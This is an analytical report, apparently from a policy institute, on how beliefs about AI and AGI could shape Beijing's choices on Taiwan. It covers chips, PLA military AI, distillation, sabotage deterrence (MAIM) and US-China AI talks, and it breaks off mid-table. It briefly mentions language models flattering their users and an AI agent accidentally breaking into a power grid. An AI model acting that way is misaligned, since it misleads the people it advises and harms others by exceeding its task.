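The phrase "silicon shield" refers to two reasons Taiwan's chips might protect it. The older one is that China needs the chips, so an attack would hurt China too. The other is that the rest of the world needs them, so other countries would defend Taiwan. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, made this second argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021, as King's College London's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* recounts.

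Export controls weaken the first kind of protection, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue, but the controls cover only a small part of the trade. Chinese factories still put large numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips into phones, computers and cars, and they would lose those in a war too. A study commissioned in 2022 by the American chip industry's trade association estimated that a blockade could cut American economic output by 11 percent and China's by 16 percent, according to Finviz, a financial website summarising reporting by *The New York Times*. The association wanted subsidies for American factories, so it had reason to emphasise the danger. But the study's figures suggest that China's economy would suffer more, even if America lost more AI chips.

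AI has strengthened the second kind of protection, at least for now. American officials have held secret briefings to warn companies such as Apple, AMD and Qualcomm that a blockade could cripple their industry, according to ABS News Service's *Taiwan Chip Risk* (2026). Many companies were slow to respond, partly because chips made in America cost more. The longer they depend on Taiwan, the more an American president would have to lose by abandoning it.

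But depending on Taiwan doesn't oblige the United States to fight for it. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting TSMC's factories can't justify going to war with a nuclear-armed China over interests that matter little to most Americans. He fears that TSMC's spending in Arizona will come to look like a bribe to keep Washington committed. Even if American forces won, the factories might be destroyed. Losing the chips is a better reason for the United States to prevent a war than to join one, because the factories would already have shut down by then.

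TSMC's expansion in Arizona will also gradually weaken this protection, though probably not before the 2030s. Until TSMC can package chips in the United States, every new fab there will still send its best AI dies across the Pacific for packaging, and a war would strand them.

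## Would military AI make Xi more confident of winning?

Even if Xi never expects AGI, ordinary military AI could affect his decision on Taiwan if he concludes that it has made the PLA good enough to win. So far he has little basis for that conclusion. The PLA uses AI in warehouses and training and is testing it for targeting and drone swarms, but there is no public evidence that it can use AI to run a battle. The greater danger is that Xi will believe the PLA has this ability before it does, since AI seems to offer a way to rely less on officers he doesn't trust.

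### What the PLA wants from AI

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization means acquiring modern ships, aircraft and tanks. Informatization connects them and turns what their sensors detect into digital data. Intelligentization adds AI, which is supposed to interpret the data and act on it faster than people can. *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, notes that a PLA strategy text of 2020 called intelligentization a "new military revolution". The PLA had therefore committed itself to AI before the war in Ukraine drew wide attention to drones.

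The Department of War calls the PLA's core operational concept "multi-domain precision warfare". The PLA would combine information from land, sea, air, space and computer networks, use AI to find the weak points in American forces, and strike them. Chinese theorists think of an enemy's military as a system that stops working once it loses a few critical parts, such as radars, communications and headquarters.

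*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from PLA-linked journals and newspapers, and finds that most of the PLA's AI research is about speeding up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. For example, if Taiwan drove a truck carrying anti-ship missiles out of a tunnel, AI would spot it in drone video, judge whether it was a decoy, predict where it was going and choose a nearby weapon to hit it. Two writers from an air defence brigade in the command responsible for Taiwan call this "order dispatch". Headquarters would issue a live list of targets and software would assign each one to a weapon, much as a ride-hailing app assigns passengers to drivers. If this worked, it would fix one of the PLA's worst weaknesses, its difficulty hitting targets it hasn't planned for.

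Modest improvements of this kind could change Xi's view of a war considerably. Suppose an invasion has four stages: disabling Taiwan's defences, crossing the strait, landing, and supplying the troops. If the PLA has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each stage, its overall chance is about 41 percent. If AI raises each figure to 90 percent, the overall chance rises to about 66 percent. But if Xi wrongly believes AI has raised them that much, he will overestimate his chances by about 25 percentage points.

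### What the PLA already has

The most detailed evidence comes from what the PLA has tried to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to recognise submarines by sound, work out the orbits of satellites, and assess damage after a strike. It also wanted one system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another to predict world events from news and other public data.

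Most of these contracts were small, many had deadlines of only three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. The PLA was probably commissioning prototypes and expecting some to fail. Probasco and her colleagues could not tell which prototypes worked or whether any unit adopted them.

The evidence that the PLA actually uses AI is better for routine work. Wang and colleagues found reports from army, navy and air force units that were using AI to manage their warehouses, and many accounts of its use in training. They found only concepts for speeding up battlefield decisions with AI and for AI systems that coordinate with one another. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concludes that the PLA has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work and adapted language models from both China and abroad.

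At its military parade in September 2025, China also showed off uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing swarms in which one person controlled more than 200 drones. But flying in formation at home is much easier than flying over the Taiwan Strait while an enemy jams the drones' signals and shoots at them.

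| Use of AI | Apparent status | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Managing supplies | In use in some units | Unit reports reviewed by Wang and colleagues |
| Training and simulation | In use | Chinese news reports |
| Analysing intelligence with language models | Probably bought, extent unknown | Recorded Future |
| Drone flying with a crewed fighter | Demonstrated | Footage of a GJ-11 drone with a J-20 jet |
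| Large drone swarms | Under test | State television |
| Finding and tracking targets | Research and prototypes | Journals and requests for bids |
| Automated choice of weapons and faster command | Concept | Articles by PLA officers |

This picture may be out of date, because the requests end in December 2024 and the articles in July 2025, before the much stronger models of 2026. The most sensitive programmes would not appear in either source. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI. The PLA can also adopt new models quickly, because it buys from civilian companies as well as its traditional suppliers. In some of its requests it specified DeepSeek models, and in others it asked for American chips.

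### Why AI appeals to a leader who distrusts his officers

The PLA uses the term "five incapables" for what its commanders do badly: judging a situation, understanding a superior's intentions, making operational decisions, deploying forces and handling the unexpected. Software that advises commanders could help with all five. Many armed forces are building such software, but Probasco and colleagues think it matters more to the PLA because its leaders have little confidence in their officers' decisions.

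Almost nobody in the PLA has combat experience, but it can use simulation as a substitute. The Department of War reports that Chinese planners use quantitative analysis and simulated battles to make their plans more "scientific", and are almost certainly adding AI to their wargames. The planners imagine a display that would let a commander compare the likely results of several plans before choosing one. The PLA also trains against professional "blue forces", units that copy American equipment, organisation and tactics.

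Xi's purges suggest that he doubts his officers' loyalty and honesty as well as their skill. Software can't join a faction or take a bribe, and it could help Beijing watch and direct distant units more closely. In one request, the PLA asked for a system to score people's security risk based on the dangerous websites they had registered on, though it was unclear whether the system would monitor soldiers or civilians.

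Heath (2025), in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, argues that the PLA exists mainly to keep the Party in power and that this makes it worse at fighting. Egypt Independent reports that other experts rejected this, pointing to China's military build-up and Xi's aim of controlling Taiwan. The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Xi may want an army that can take Taiwan but could never threaten him. AI appears to offer him such an army.

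### How AI could mislead him

AI learns from data, and the PLA has none from fighting a modern war. Wang and colleagues found Chinese researchers complaining of a shortage of data on underwater sensing and complex air combat, both of which would matter in a fight over Taiwan. Exercises can fill only part of the gap. In 2024 Taiwan detected about 2,771 Chinese military aircraft in its air defence identification zone, an area beyond its airspace where it monitors approaching planes, up from 972 in 2021. Those flights probably taught the PLA a lot about how Taiwan's radars and pilots behave in peacetime, but in a war the Taiwanese would turn off some radars, move their launchers and set out decoys.

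A subtler problem with simulations is that the plan that scores best tends to be one whose chances the simulation has overestimated. Faster computers make this worse by letting planners test more plans. Suppose, to use invented figures, that staff officers test 20 plans, each with a real 40 percent chance of success, in a simulation whose estimates are typically off by 15 points in either direction. The best-looking plan will on average show about 68 percent, because it is the one the simulation overestimated most. If AI lets them test 1,000 plans, the best will show about 89 percent, even though its real chance is still 40 percent. Planners can reduce this bias by making the simulation more accurate, but that is very hard without a war to check it against.

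People also bias the data that a military AI would use. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, points out that Chinese subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders. A wargame needs figures for how many missiles will work and how well each brigade shoots, and the same subordinates supply them. Jones and colleagues list falsified evaluation and proficiency reports among the effects of corruption in the PLA. A computer could turn such reports into a precise forecast that looks more trustworthy than the officers who wrote them.

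Language models tend to agree with their users, so they could add to the flattery. Chinese rules also penalise AI output that damages the PLA's image. Wang and colleagues found no articles on making military AI politically reliable, and suggest that the PLA may take its reliability for granted. If the PLA's advisers used software built from civilian models trained to describe the PLA favourably, that software might be poor at explaining how the PLA could lose. That is a guess, and a competent military laboratory could retrain the model.

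PLA writers know about many of these dangers. Some warn of "information cocoons", in which commanders see only what the software selects for them, and of hallucinations, in which AI produces plausible falsehoods. Others expect AI to change the fog of war without removing it. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found similar doubts among Chinese defence experts writing between 2020 and 2022. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel, raises the possibility that such doubts haven't restrained the PLA enough. The doubts matter for Taiwan only if they reach Xi, and he may never hear of those published in an engineer's journal article.

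AI could also make Xi more cautious. Sensors that count missiles directly, or software that spots faked maintenance records, might show him how unready his forces were. He would probably be more willing to believe a machine than a general he suspected of lying. But the people who install the sensors, maintain them and brief him on the results would all have to be honest.

### What AI does for Taiwan and the United States

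Taiwan is using similar technology to make an invasion look hopeless. *China & Taiwan Update, September 11, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that the cabinet has proposed extra money to speed up domestic defence projects, on top of the six-year drone budget the legislature passed in August. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes a plan to deter Beijing with the island's technology, from chips to drone swarms, though the plan faces political and commercial obstacles. Taiwan's drone industry is small, and it has to avoid parts from China, which dominates the world market.

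Undersea drones may be the cheapest useful weapons. Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States and its allies build large numbers of inexpensive ones to gather intelligence, lay mines and attack ships. The Chinese navy has been slow to develop ways of finding submarines, so the drones would be hard to stop.

AI also makes preparations for a crossing harder to hide. Satellites could already photograph the build-up for an invasion, and software can search far more of their pictures than human analysts can. American agencies saw Russia's build-up around Ukraine months before the 2022 invasion, though pictures show preparations more clearly than they show whether a leader intends to attack.

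Relying more on AI would give the PLA more to fear from American hackers. Jones and colleagues want the United States to attack Chinese military networks in wartime to create confusion between commanders and political commissars. PLA researchers already worry about hidden backdoors in their AI and attacks on the computing centres and power plants that support it. Xi can't easily find out whether an American model has discovered a flaw in the software that controls his drones, and Anthropic's Mythos, which alarmed Chinese officials this year, gives him particular reason to wonder. But Probasco and colleagues point out that the American lead in models doesn't guarantee a lead in military use, because armed forces can be slow to adopt what companies invent.

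### Does AI favour attack or defence across the strait?

Military AI would probably favour the defender in an invasion. Chinese ships would have to cross open water, where sensors could easily find them, while Taiwan could hide its launchers among buildings, tunnels and mountains. Short-range drones are cheap, and Taiwan could use them near its beaches. China would need larger drones to fly across the strait, or ships to carry the small ones. Ukraine, which has hardly any navy, sank Russian warships with missiles and explosive sea drones and pushed the Black Sea Fleet away from much of the Ukrainian coast. People steered most of those drones remotely, so this is better evidence about cheap weapons than about AI.

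China's manufacturing capacity is a strong counterargument. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI may give large numbers of cheap weapons an advantage over a few expensive ones, and China makes more cheap drones than any other country. Thousands of them could exhaust Taiwan's air defences before any troops sailed. Better targeting could also expose the mobile launchers that Taiwan's defence depends on.

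AI that finds submarines might matter even more. The PLA has published many requests for AI that could detect objects underwater, presumably to find American submarines. If it could track them reliably, Xi would lose one of his best reasons for caution. The shortage of underwater data suggests that the PLA is not close to doing this. But a breakthrough would be secret, so Xi could know about it while Taiwan and the United States did not.

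In a blockade, Taiwan would depend on ships bringing fuel across the water, and China would use drones and sensors to hunt them. AI that makes the sea more dangerous for large ships would help Taiwan against an invasion but help China in a blockade. If Xi understands this, military AI may move him towards a blockade without making him more willing to land troops.

Uncrewed weapons could also make it politically easier to start using force. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology have warned that a "hegemonic country", plainly meaning the United States, will be more willing to intervene abroad once it has autonomous weapons. The same reasoning applies to Beijing, which could lose drones in a blockade without having to explain sailors' deaths to their families. But an invasion would still need tens of thousands of soldiers.

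### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at their November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*) and added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

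Voice of America reported that month that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement. According to Thorbecke's December article, *The AI arms race has a new front*, China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That repeats a line from Xi's July speech and isn't specifically about war. In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing.

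*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes in its headline that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. Human involvement could mean that an officer approves every shot, or that an officer sends a drone swarm into the strait and lets it choose which ships to sink. The term "major" is just as vague. Neither government could check the other's compliance without inspecting its military software, which neither is likely to allow.

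The understanding therefore gives Taiwan little protection. It addresses weapons that act alone, but a disastrous war is more likely to start because a leader trusts bad advice, and a human would still be making that decision. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications rarely discuss how AI might escalate a conflict, though such work may be secret or left to civilian experts. Probasco and colleagues recommend that Washington and Beijing discuss software that advises commanders, but they doubt that either government will accept binding limits on it.

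## Could views on AGI lead Beijing to wait, bargain or use other means?

The beliefs that Xi most probably holds about AGI give him reasons to wait, bargain or use other means short of war. If he expects China to catch up, he gains by waiting. If he worries that someone will lose control of AI, he has a reason to keep talking to Washington. Even if he fears an American lead, China can narrow it by copying, buying, stealing and bargaining, which would do China far less harm than a war over Taiwan. But some of his reasons for patience will weaken by the early 2030s, and fear that someone will lose control of AI could also motivate sabotage.

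### Reasons to wait

A country has no motive for preventive war unless it expects to become weaker, and China's AI companies don't expect that. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that the companies see themselves as fast followers. They think they can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and build on the results. This works well while the lag stays short. But if American AI began to improve itself, a nine-month lag could mean a much bigger gap between the two countries' AI capabilities.

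Many specialists also doubt that a lead would be decisive. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that people who work on nuclear security find it very hard to believe that superintelligence would let one country disarm another. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that losing the race would be much less frightening if a lead were not decisive, because the losers might catch up. But Beijing hears the opposite from Scott Bessent, Washington's lead on AI. According to Sheehan, Bessent has said that it would all be over for America if China won in AI. If Xi believes that an American victory would mean the same for China, he has less reason to wait.

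Leaders who care most about spreading AI through industry have another reason to wait. Thompson quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly, through robots and other contact with the physical world. On that view, the country with the most factories and the best supply of robot parts would gain an advantage over time. Qian warns that each country may be imagining a future that suits its existing strengths. If so, Xi could be waiting for a kind of AGI that arrives too late to help him.

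A war would also hurt China's AI companies badly. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke in July, reports that Chinese companies still train their leading models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which they use through partners outside China. They also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, because few people in China pay for chatbots. Washington could cut off much of that computing power within days of an attack, and sanctions would threaten the foreign revenue.

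China's reliance on foreign chips will probably become a weaker reason for restraint. Graylin and colleagues cite projections made in Congress that China will be able to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H200 in 2028. Their Chinese contacts think usable domestic EUV machines are about five years away. By 2031 or so, China might lose much less from being cut off from foreign chips. But by then TSMC should be packaging chips in Arizona, so an attack on Taiwan would also do less to slow the Americans. So there may never be a time when China can easily bear the loss of foreign chips and America still can't.

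Fear of losing control of AI gives Beijing a reason to keep talks open, because it cannot protect itself alone against an AI that escapes from an American laboratory. It needs warnings that it would not get in a war. However, the same fear could justify sabotage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a formal model in which the country that is behind is also completely ruined if its rival builds AGI and fails to align it. A Chinese leader convinced that this was about to happen might try to stop the American project by any available means.

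For now the fear is probably too weak to have either effect. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese regulators still mostly think of safety as controlling information, and that few laboratories treat loss of control as a priority. They expect Beijing to be more interested in keeping AI away from people who would use it for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

### Cheaper ways to narrow the gap

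China's main alternative to fighting over chips is to make its own. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei showed a system that links up to 8,192 of its chips, which partly makes up for each chip's weakness. Users say Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and engineers lose time adapting models to them. Graylin and colleagues conclude that export controls still hurt Chinese companies, but that these companies have learned to manage the shortage, so tightening the controls further would achieve less than it once did.

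Chinese companies can also get foreign hardware, legally or illegally. The size of the smuggling trade is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be at most about a seventh of the chips China is thought to have added that year, though smugglers deal in the restricted kinds, which are more powerful.

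Recruitment may matter more in the long run. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The prototype is part of a state-backed effort that involves thousands of engineers but costs far less than a war would. If the effort succeeds, it will remove China's worst bottleneck. Invading Taiwan could not do that, because ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands.

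Espionage would demand even less of Beijing. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes security at Western AI laboratories as "shockingly lax", though the paper is more than a year old and some companies have since tightened their security. Rendall and colleagues note that some specialists expect spying to make any country's lead short-lived. Xi might well find that reassuring, because his intelligence services could use spying to erode an American lead.

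Beijing can use rare earths to slow the Americans down as well as to catch up. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced rules under which foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing them, with special scrutiny of materials for advanced chips. Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later. Beijing suspended the new rules for a year, and China won a concession on technology controls without using force: Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it.

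Beijing has kept this leverage. Financial News (2026) reports that the May summit produced no specific agreement on rare earths, only an American statement that China would address US concerns about shortages of yttrium, neodymium and other metals. Xi can use the leverage again for now, but it won't last forever, because other countries are opening mines and refineries.

### The dispute over distillation

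Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A company can also send millions of questions to a competitor's model and train on the replies, which spares it much of the computing power and experimentation that the original required.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government "likely" knew about it. The companies allegedly avoided geographical restrictions by using grey-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations" and sharing premium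 subscriptions bought in bulk. The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

China's foreign and commerce ministries responded rather differently to the accusations. In Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026), foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning says she has not read the reports, and she credits China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless but spent much of its statement defending distillation as a common and neutral technique. It added that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington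 punished Chinese companies, and in the same statement offered constructive talks on AI.

The agencies are probably right that large-scale distillation took place, but their account has flaws. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were not released until August and September 2025. It is also unclear how much of China's progress depends on distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes one American official who sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several.

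How much Chinese models depend on copying American ones matters for how long Xi is willing to wait. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models in July. If Chinese models owe most of their progress to copying, the gap could widen again once American companies learn to stop it. Distillation also requires access to a model, so if an American company kept its best model for its own research, Chinese companies could not distil it.

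### Could each side deter the other by threatening its AI projects?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest another alternative in the same paper in which they warn about Taiwan. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, each government holds back from trying to dominate the world through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Rivals might begin with cyberattacks and could eventually bomb data centres.

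In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would allow a rival to turn a lead in AI into permanent supremacy. If governments are going to threaten sabotage anyway, they should do so predictably. Their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), therefore includes better communication between the two governments, and data centres built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. MAIM could make Taiwan safer, because if Xi were confident that he could stop an American breakthrough at the last moment, he would not need to attack chip factories years in advance.

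The last moment would be hard to recognise. AI Frontiers points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, as American officials apparently did before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. A government could miss a real breakthrough, or attack an ordinary data centre after mistaking it for a bid for superintelligence. Each side might also strike early because it expected the other to. Spying to monitor a rival's project also looks much like spying to steal from it.

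MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in a way that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* sets out as a formula. In a nuclear stand-off, a government gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the loss from acting, whatever the outcome. Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. With a 90 percent chance of success, the strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 122. With a 10 percent chance, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. A country deters attack by hiding enough missiles to keep π low.

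In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the loser cannot retaliate afterwards, so fear of retaliation gives the leader no reason to hold back. But the model assumes that the first country with AGI would dominate every other country completely. If Fearon is right that China's nuclear weapons would still protect it, China could retaliate even if it lost. It would also have much less to fear from losing, and less need for MAIM.

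It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a major project, and missile strikes on American soil would start the war Xi hoped to avoid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put most of their hope in cooperation and add only that "carefully crafted" deterrence might help. If Chinese planners accepted the logic of MAIM but thought American data centres too risky to hit, they might instead decide that Taiwan's chip factories were the safest target.

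### Why would Beijing choose Taiwan instead?

Less damaging alternatives don't have to work perfectly to weaken the case for war. In the row of the earlier table most favorable to war, Xi would fight if the loss he feared was more than about two and a half times the damage from the war. But that threshold applies only if China has no other way to avoid the loss.

Suppose instead, again with invented figures, that copying, smuggling, espionage and domestic chips give China a 30 percent chance of avoiding the feared loss without a war. A war would end most distillation and rented computing, so assume that the chance in a war is still 50 percent. Fighting would then add only 20 percentage points. If Xi is still 90 percent sure that AGI is near and 90 percent sure that it would be decisive, multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 by 0.2 gives 0.162, so fighting would be worthwhile only if the feared loss were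 more than six times as great as the harm from the war.

Beijing might still act against Taiwan if milder measures stopped working. Most of those measures help China follow American advances but do little to slow them. If American companies kept their best models private and those models began to improve themselves, China would have less to copy and more reason to disrupt the supply of chips. Rare-earth export controls would hurt American industry, but they would do far less damage to American AI than the loss of Taiwan's chip factories.

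The other reason is that espionage and distillation cannot bring about unification. A leader already close to attacking Taiwan for political reasons could treat the damage to American AI as an extra benefit.

### The AI talks of 2026

Beijing has been trying alternatives to war all year. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concludes that Xi used the May summit to buy time. He wanted to extend the trade truce, head off new tariffs and export controls, and get Washington to restrain Taiwan. He and Trump agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, even though the White House had recently accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports.

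The talks became more specific in September. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents, keeping chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents' summit that week ended without a formal AI agreement. Late on 25 September, though, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. Nobody has explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

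On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. Thorbecke reports that Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

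A warning channel could be useful in a crisis over Taiwan. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for the start of an attack, and a quick call could prevent a disaster. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also promised faster work on communications between their armed forces. But these measures don't limit how fast either country develops AI, so they would not reassure a Chinese leader who fears an American lead.

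Distrust is the main obstacle to stronger cooperation. Graylin and colleagues met many Chinese experts who were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its promises. One precedent they cite is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for avoiding collisions. The two sides didn't need to trust each other, because each captain could see whether the other ship was following the rules. The American and Chinese governments can't yet monitor each other's AI laboratories as easily.

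### Could chips, arms sales and Taiwan be traded together?

Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues fairly clearly what Beijing wants on technology. They most often asked for Washington to take companies such as Alibaba and Tencent off its blacklists. They also wanted access to TSMC, which they considered easier to get than EUV machines. They did not ask for Huawei's removal, because the company has accepted that its listing is permanent.

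Granting the TSMC request could make Taiwan safer. If Chinese companies could again order their best chips from Taiwanese factories, China would lose more by attacking them, which would partly restore the silicon shield. But those companies would also build more powerful AI, some of which the PLA would use. Washington would have to weigh that danger against the lower risk of an attack on Taiwan.

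Trump has hinted at a wider deal by calling the $14 billion arms package a negotiating chip. In September the Heritage Foundation (2026) expected Beijing to press Washington to keep delaying the package and to try to move American policy closer to its position on Taiwan. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, reports that Trump told Xi the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". This is an old American formula, weaker than the promise to "oppose" independence that Beijing has long wanted.

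So far the two governments have not combined Taiwan and AI chips into one deal. Washington was still holding back arms for Taiwan when it tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If Washington had been offering Beijing a package, it would probably not have taken a harder line on chips after making a concession on Taiwan. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

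A formal bargain would be very hard to make. Xi refuses to renounce force, and he could not openly accept chips in exchange for restraint without implying that China's claim to Taiwan is negotiable. Trump could stop an arms sale, but he or his successor could approve it later, while China would keep any chips it had already received. Congress and Taiwan's government would resist a deal that exchanged the island's defences for trade. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that AGI might one day help governments monitor agreements and bind themselves to promises, but that help is not available to Xi and Trump.

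A loose, unwritten exchange is more likely. Washington might delay weapons for Taiwan and relax a few chip rules, while Beijing kept exporting minerals and held fewer large drills around the island. To Vima (2026) describes Xi's "strategic stability" framework as an attempt to make Trump more predictable for the rest of his term and beyond. This arrangement would give Xi good reason to wait until at least January 2029, when Trump leaves office. But if the next president cancelled it, a Chinese leader who had counted on bargaining might react sharply.

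### Which policy does each belief favour?

If Xi's only aim were to slow American AI, a blockade would achieve almost as much as an invasion, and he could lift it if Washington made concessions. He would prefer an invasion only if he wanted the island itself. The table assumes that Xi holds each belief firmly and that the older influences on his Taiwan policy don't change.

| What Xi believes | Likely Taiwan policy | Reason |
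|---|---|---|
| AI is mainly a way to raise productivity | Delay, with today's level of pressure | A war would cost China markets and technology, and AI sets no deadline |
| AGI is near, but China can copy it soon afterwards | Delay | A war would cut off the models and computing power that help China catch up |
| China will build a decisive AGI first | Delay | Beijing could demand far more from Taipei and Washington later |
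| Any country might lose control of AGI, and Washington will cooperate | Delay, perhaps with fewer drills | China needs American warnings and information |
| America is ahead, but will make concessions | Pressure short of war, such as drills or a brief quarantine | Pressure adds to China's bargaining power without ending the talks |
| America's lead will be decisive in several years, and cheaper measures have failed | Blockade | It would stop most new chips, and Beijing could still call it off |
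| American AI will soon make Taiwan impossible to take, and the PLA can win now | Invasion | Xi would see a last chance to achieve unification by force |

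## How much does AGI change the risk of war when intentions are unknown?

Nobody outside Xi's circle knows what he believes about AGI, so outsiders can only give each possible belief a probability and average the risk of war across them. With plausible numbers, AGI adds a little to the risk today but could add a lot if Xi came to fear a decisive American lead. Outsiders can't check this estimate against published forecasts, because none of the main ones covers how AI would affect Beijing's decision. What Washington says and does about AI can also change Xi's beliefs, which further complicates the estimate.

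### What forecasters expect

Some forecasts come from websites where people put odds on future events. On Metaculus, volunteers compete to forecast accurately. Its questions include *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) and a smaller one on a blockade, *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (Metaculus, 2023). Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* is a market where traders use play money. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* covers only six months at a time.

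Other forecasts come from surveys of specialists. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of strategists from 72 countries by the Atlantic Council, a Washington institute. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports a CSIS survey of former US officials and China specialists. *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025) is a Council on Foreign Relations poll of officials and academics.

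| Source | Date | Question | Sample | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
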